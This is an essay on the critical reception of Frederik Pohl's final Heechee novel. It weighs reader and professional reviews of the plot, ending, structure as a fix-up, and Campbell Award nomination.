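A reader on Goodreads objects that one exploding star isn't much of a threat to the Core. Its stars are light years apart and the Heechee have faster-than-light ships, so people on other worlds would have years to leave. This is right about other star systems. If the nearest inhabited one is four light years away, the Heechee have four years to evacuate it, while 160,000 years pass outside, which ought to be long enough for somebody to send more ships. But planets orbiting the star itself would have almost no warning, since light from the sun takes only about eight minutes to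 reach a planet as close as Earth. Wan could still kill everyone on a world, or on several if he can use the weapon more than once.

The publisher describes Stan and Estrella as perhaps the galaxy's last hope, with Klara and Marc Antony as their allies. The fullest accounts of the ending come from readers, and one on Goodreads gives the credit to Marc Antony, whose second job is security for humans and Heechee. He is the obvious candidate because nobody living in the Core can react in time to what Wan does outside it, whereas Marc Antony, a machine mind who roams the galaxy, can follow Wan from day to day.

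Marc Antony may be too good at this. Another Goodreads reader notes how easily he overpowers other artificial intelligences and wonders how Wan accomplishes anything. A third complains that any ending will look like a deus ex machina when the cast includes some of the richest people in the galaxy, aliens with almost limitless technology and superfast machine minds. Kirkus calls the book "undramatic", which is easy to understand if its villain is a spoiled man whom its hero can easily outthink. An earlier critic, David Samuelson, had complained of melodrama in Pohl's fiction, according to *Pohl, Frederik 1919–*, but nobody seems to have made that complaint about this book.

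McClune, who must decide whether to help his owner or resist him, could have supplied some of the missing suspense, but no reviewer reveals his choice. Klara's part is also vague, though the publisher describes her as a rich woman who wants to use her money for good. She may still have her body at the end, since one Goodreads reader finished the book wondering about the "flesh existence" of a woman with a computer assistant, presumably Klara.

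### Governor Estrella

With Wan out of the way, Pohl turns to family life and politics. According to readers on Goodreads, Stan and Estrella marry and have a child. Stan runs for governor of the human race, loses to Estrella, and takes it well. Another reader noticed that Pohl tends to introduce women by their looks, but thought him fairly non-sexist for his generation and said the book's last sentence confirmed it. That sentence may be about Estrella's victory.

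By one Goodreads reader's count, the couple have spent about seven months in the Core while some 23,000 years have passed on Earth. In that time nearly everyone outside has either gone into machine storage or moved to the Core. Another reader sees hints that the people who stayed outside have become decadent and prefer life as stored minds. If these readers are right, the Foe judged humanity correctly when they left people alone in the 1987 novel, because most of those who stayed outside later gave up their bodies.

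Pauline Finch, who reviewed the novel for Bookreporter, liked how ordinary the couple's choices are. Although governor of the human race is an unusual job, she means that Stan and Estrella want to make better lives for themselves and for all the "displaced beings" the Heechee brought home as living souvenirs. These probably include Old Ones, whom Wan wants back as his property.

The election also contrasts Stan with Wan. Both were lonely boys who lost their parents, but Wan has grown up unable to forgive anyone who ever frustrated him, while Stan loses the largest election in history to his own wife and doesn't mind. The ending is mild for a story about mass murder, and one Goodreads reader expected more than a wedding and a birth from such an enormous saga. But a space battle would have shown only that somebody was stronger than Wan, whereas the election shows Stan accepting that he won't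 get his way, which Wan has never managed to do.

### Did Pohl mean to stop there?

Tor advertised "a triumphant new Gateway adventure", with no suggestion that it was the last. Kirkus thought Pohl had left room for at least one more, and Motor hoped he would write it. The bookseller Powell's reprints a blurb by Jack Williamson, Pohl's friend and collaborator, that could pass for an announcement. It begins by saying that Pohl "ends his great classic, Gateway, with tantalizing riddles". But the riddles Williamson lists are who the Heechee were, why they left and where they went, and he adds that Pohl is now answering them. He must mean the end of the first novel. (Pohl had answered most of them by 1984, but a blurb writer can't be expected to mention that.)

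Pohl's working habits don't suggest that he was building towards a planned finale. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Michael Page* (2020), Page, who wrote the study *Frederik Pohl* (University of Illinois Press), says Pohl wrote four pages every day, whether they took half an hour or sixteen hours. Pohl did some planning, but Page thinks he then let the story and characters develop as he wrote. He kept going back to the Heechee because they fascinated him.

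A few details suggest that Pohl was wrapping up the series. According to LibraryThing, he dedicated the novel to Ian Ballantine, whose firm had published him since the 1950s and brought out most of the earlier Heechee books. A Goodreads reader also mentions an afterword in which Pohl admits he was wrong to put suns and planets inside a black hole. That admission rules out the Core, so he might not have made it if he had planned a seventh novel. But Pohl enjoyed reading about science at least as much as he enjoyed science fiction, and may just have wanted to correct the mistake.

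The time the book covers is better evidence that it ends the series. LibraryThing lists it as sixth in the series but second in story order, because it starts while prospectors are still flying ships without knowing where they will go. It continues until tens of thousands of years after the other books. Pohl could have set another novel in those intervening years, or followed Estrella's term of office, but he left no familiar human civilisation to return to after the book's ending.

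Pohl lived almost nine years after the novel came out but published no seventh Heechee book. He did publish *The Last Theorem* with Arthur C. Clarke in 2008 and *All the Lives He Led* in 2011, when he was 91. He died on 2 September 2013, aged 93, according to *The Gateway Games of Legend (Preceded by the Legend of Gateway)* (2018), an article about the computer games based on the series. When Page visited him a few months earlier, Pohl was excited about an idea for a magazine that would reprint science fiction from the 1940s, 50s and 60s. If he ever wrote that he was finished with the Heechee, it was most likely on his blog, which by 2020 was available only through the Internet Archive. He probably wrote an ending that could close the series without having decided that this book would be the last.

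### Two stars and an awkward nomination

Publishers Weekly and Kirkus both gave the novel starred reviews. Kirkus's star is more surprising, because in 1987 the magazine had called *The Annals of the Heechee* the dullest book in the series. Frieda Murray reviewed the new novel for *Booklist*, and Author Wars lists a review by Russell Letson in the October 2004 issue of *Locus*.

The book was also a finalist for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which goes to the best science fiction novel published in the United States, according to Locus Online's *Campbell Award Finalists* (2005). Pohl had won it for *Gateway* in 1978. This time Richard Morgan's *Market Forces* won, and Pohl was one of nine finalists below the top three, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *John W. Campbell Memorial Award 2005*. The eight judges listed there included Pohl's wife, Elizabeth Anne Hull, and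 the chair, James Gunn, a longtime friend whom Pohl had once represented as an agent. Hull may have stood aside when the others discussed the book, but the nomination would carry more weight if neither she nor Gunn had been on the panel.

Reviewers mostly agreed about the book's tone. Publishers Weekly said it combines adventure with "compassionate satire" and called Pohl's faith in humanity "tempered" and "hard-won". That seems fair, since the novel includes the Crabbers, who burn down one another's cities shortly before their sun explodes. Motor, who gave the book eight out of ten, enjoyed the misunderstandings between the amiable Heechee and the slightly clueless Stan. Finch was more impressed by how Pohl writes about being different. Pohl expects both the disfigured Estrella and the disturbed Achiever to become more fully themselves.

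Reviewers disagreed about whether the book suits newcomers. Jackie Cassada praised its accessibility in *Library Journal*, in a passage that Powell's quotes, while Wright firmly advises newcomers to start elsewhere. How well the book works for them may depend on how far they get. They can follow the story of a poor boy in Istanbul who wants to go into space without having read the earlier books, but later chapters bring back Klara, Wan and Sigfrid von Shrink with years of history behind them. Motor warns that new readers may get lost among the "prayer fans, Ones, Twos and Fives". The numbers are types of Heechee ship, named for how many people they carry. Even a fan can get them wrong, as Motor does here, since the ships come only in Ones, Threes and Fives.

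The LibraryThing reader found more personality in the machine minds than in the people. Wright, a professional reviewer, gives this view some support by counting Marc Antony, one of the machine minds, among the most interesting characters. The plot helps Marc Antony, because he has two jobs and knows what is going on, while Stan and Estrella spend months in the Core waiting for somebody to explain things to them.

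### Is it a novel?

Motor's one serious complaint is that the book is disjointed. The threads eventually come together, but Motor found it "more of a tour of the Gateway universe" than a story. Kirkus calls it a "grab-bag yarn" and Finch finds it "somewhat meandering". Publishers Weekly admired the jumps, saying that Pohl "flips nimbly" between characters and stars. Wright thinks the jumps will disconcert newcomers, but his review is hardly independent of Motor's. The two share several passages almost word for word, including the same slip ("a big chunk part of the novel"), so one reviewer presumably borrowed from the other, unless they are the same person.

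Both reviews partly excuse the jumps by pointing to the time gap, with some justification. If Pohl leaves Stan in the Core and spends a month with Klara outside, Stan has lived through only about a minute by the time Pohl returns to him. Pohl therefore can't run their stories side by side, as he could if they lived in different cities. One Goodreads reader also complains that people keep breaking off just before they tell Stan and Estrella something important. Visitors from outside have a good reason to hurry, since even a short explanation takes months of time at home, but the Core's own residents don't. As the same reader points out, a machine mind could also leave a recording.

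Motor found Klara's chapters the least like part of the novel, and the time gap doesn't excuse them, because her expedition takes place entirely outside the Core. Pohl could have linked them to Stan's story, since in the magazine version Ibarruru sets off for the Core at the end and could easily have become Stan's neighbour. Either he didn't use this link or it wasn't enough. A better explanation is that Pohl had written Klara's novella to stand alone, with its own mystery and ending, which left very little for the other chapters to continue.

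The book's origin as a fix-up, a novel assembled from shorter stories, explains its disjointedness but doesn't really excuse it, since Pohl could have published a collection instead. In a 1970 interview quoted in *Pohl, Frederik 1919–*, he complained that publishers wanted endless novels but had little room for short stories, so writers padded their short ideas out to 60,000 words. A fix-up at least avoids the padding, but the breaks between the stories are still noticeable. According to a Goodreads reader, some chapters are in the first person and others in the third.

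*Gateway* cuts between the asteroid and Broadhead's sessions with his computer psychoanalyst, but both strands are about Broadhead and his guilt. The last novel has no central character to hold it together. Broadhead is offstage, and Stan, the boy of the title, doesn't know about much of what happens. When a commenter on Slashdot challenged Motor's favourable score, Motor conceded that the book didn't work all that well as a novel, but said it was enjoyable as a series of short stories.
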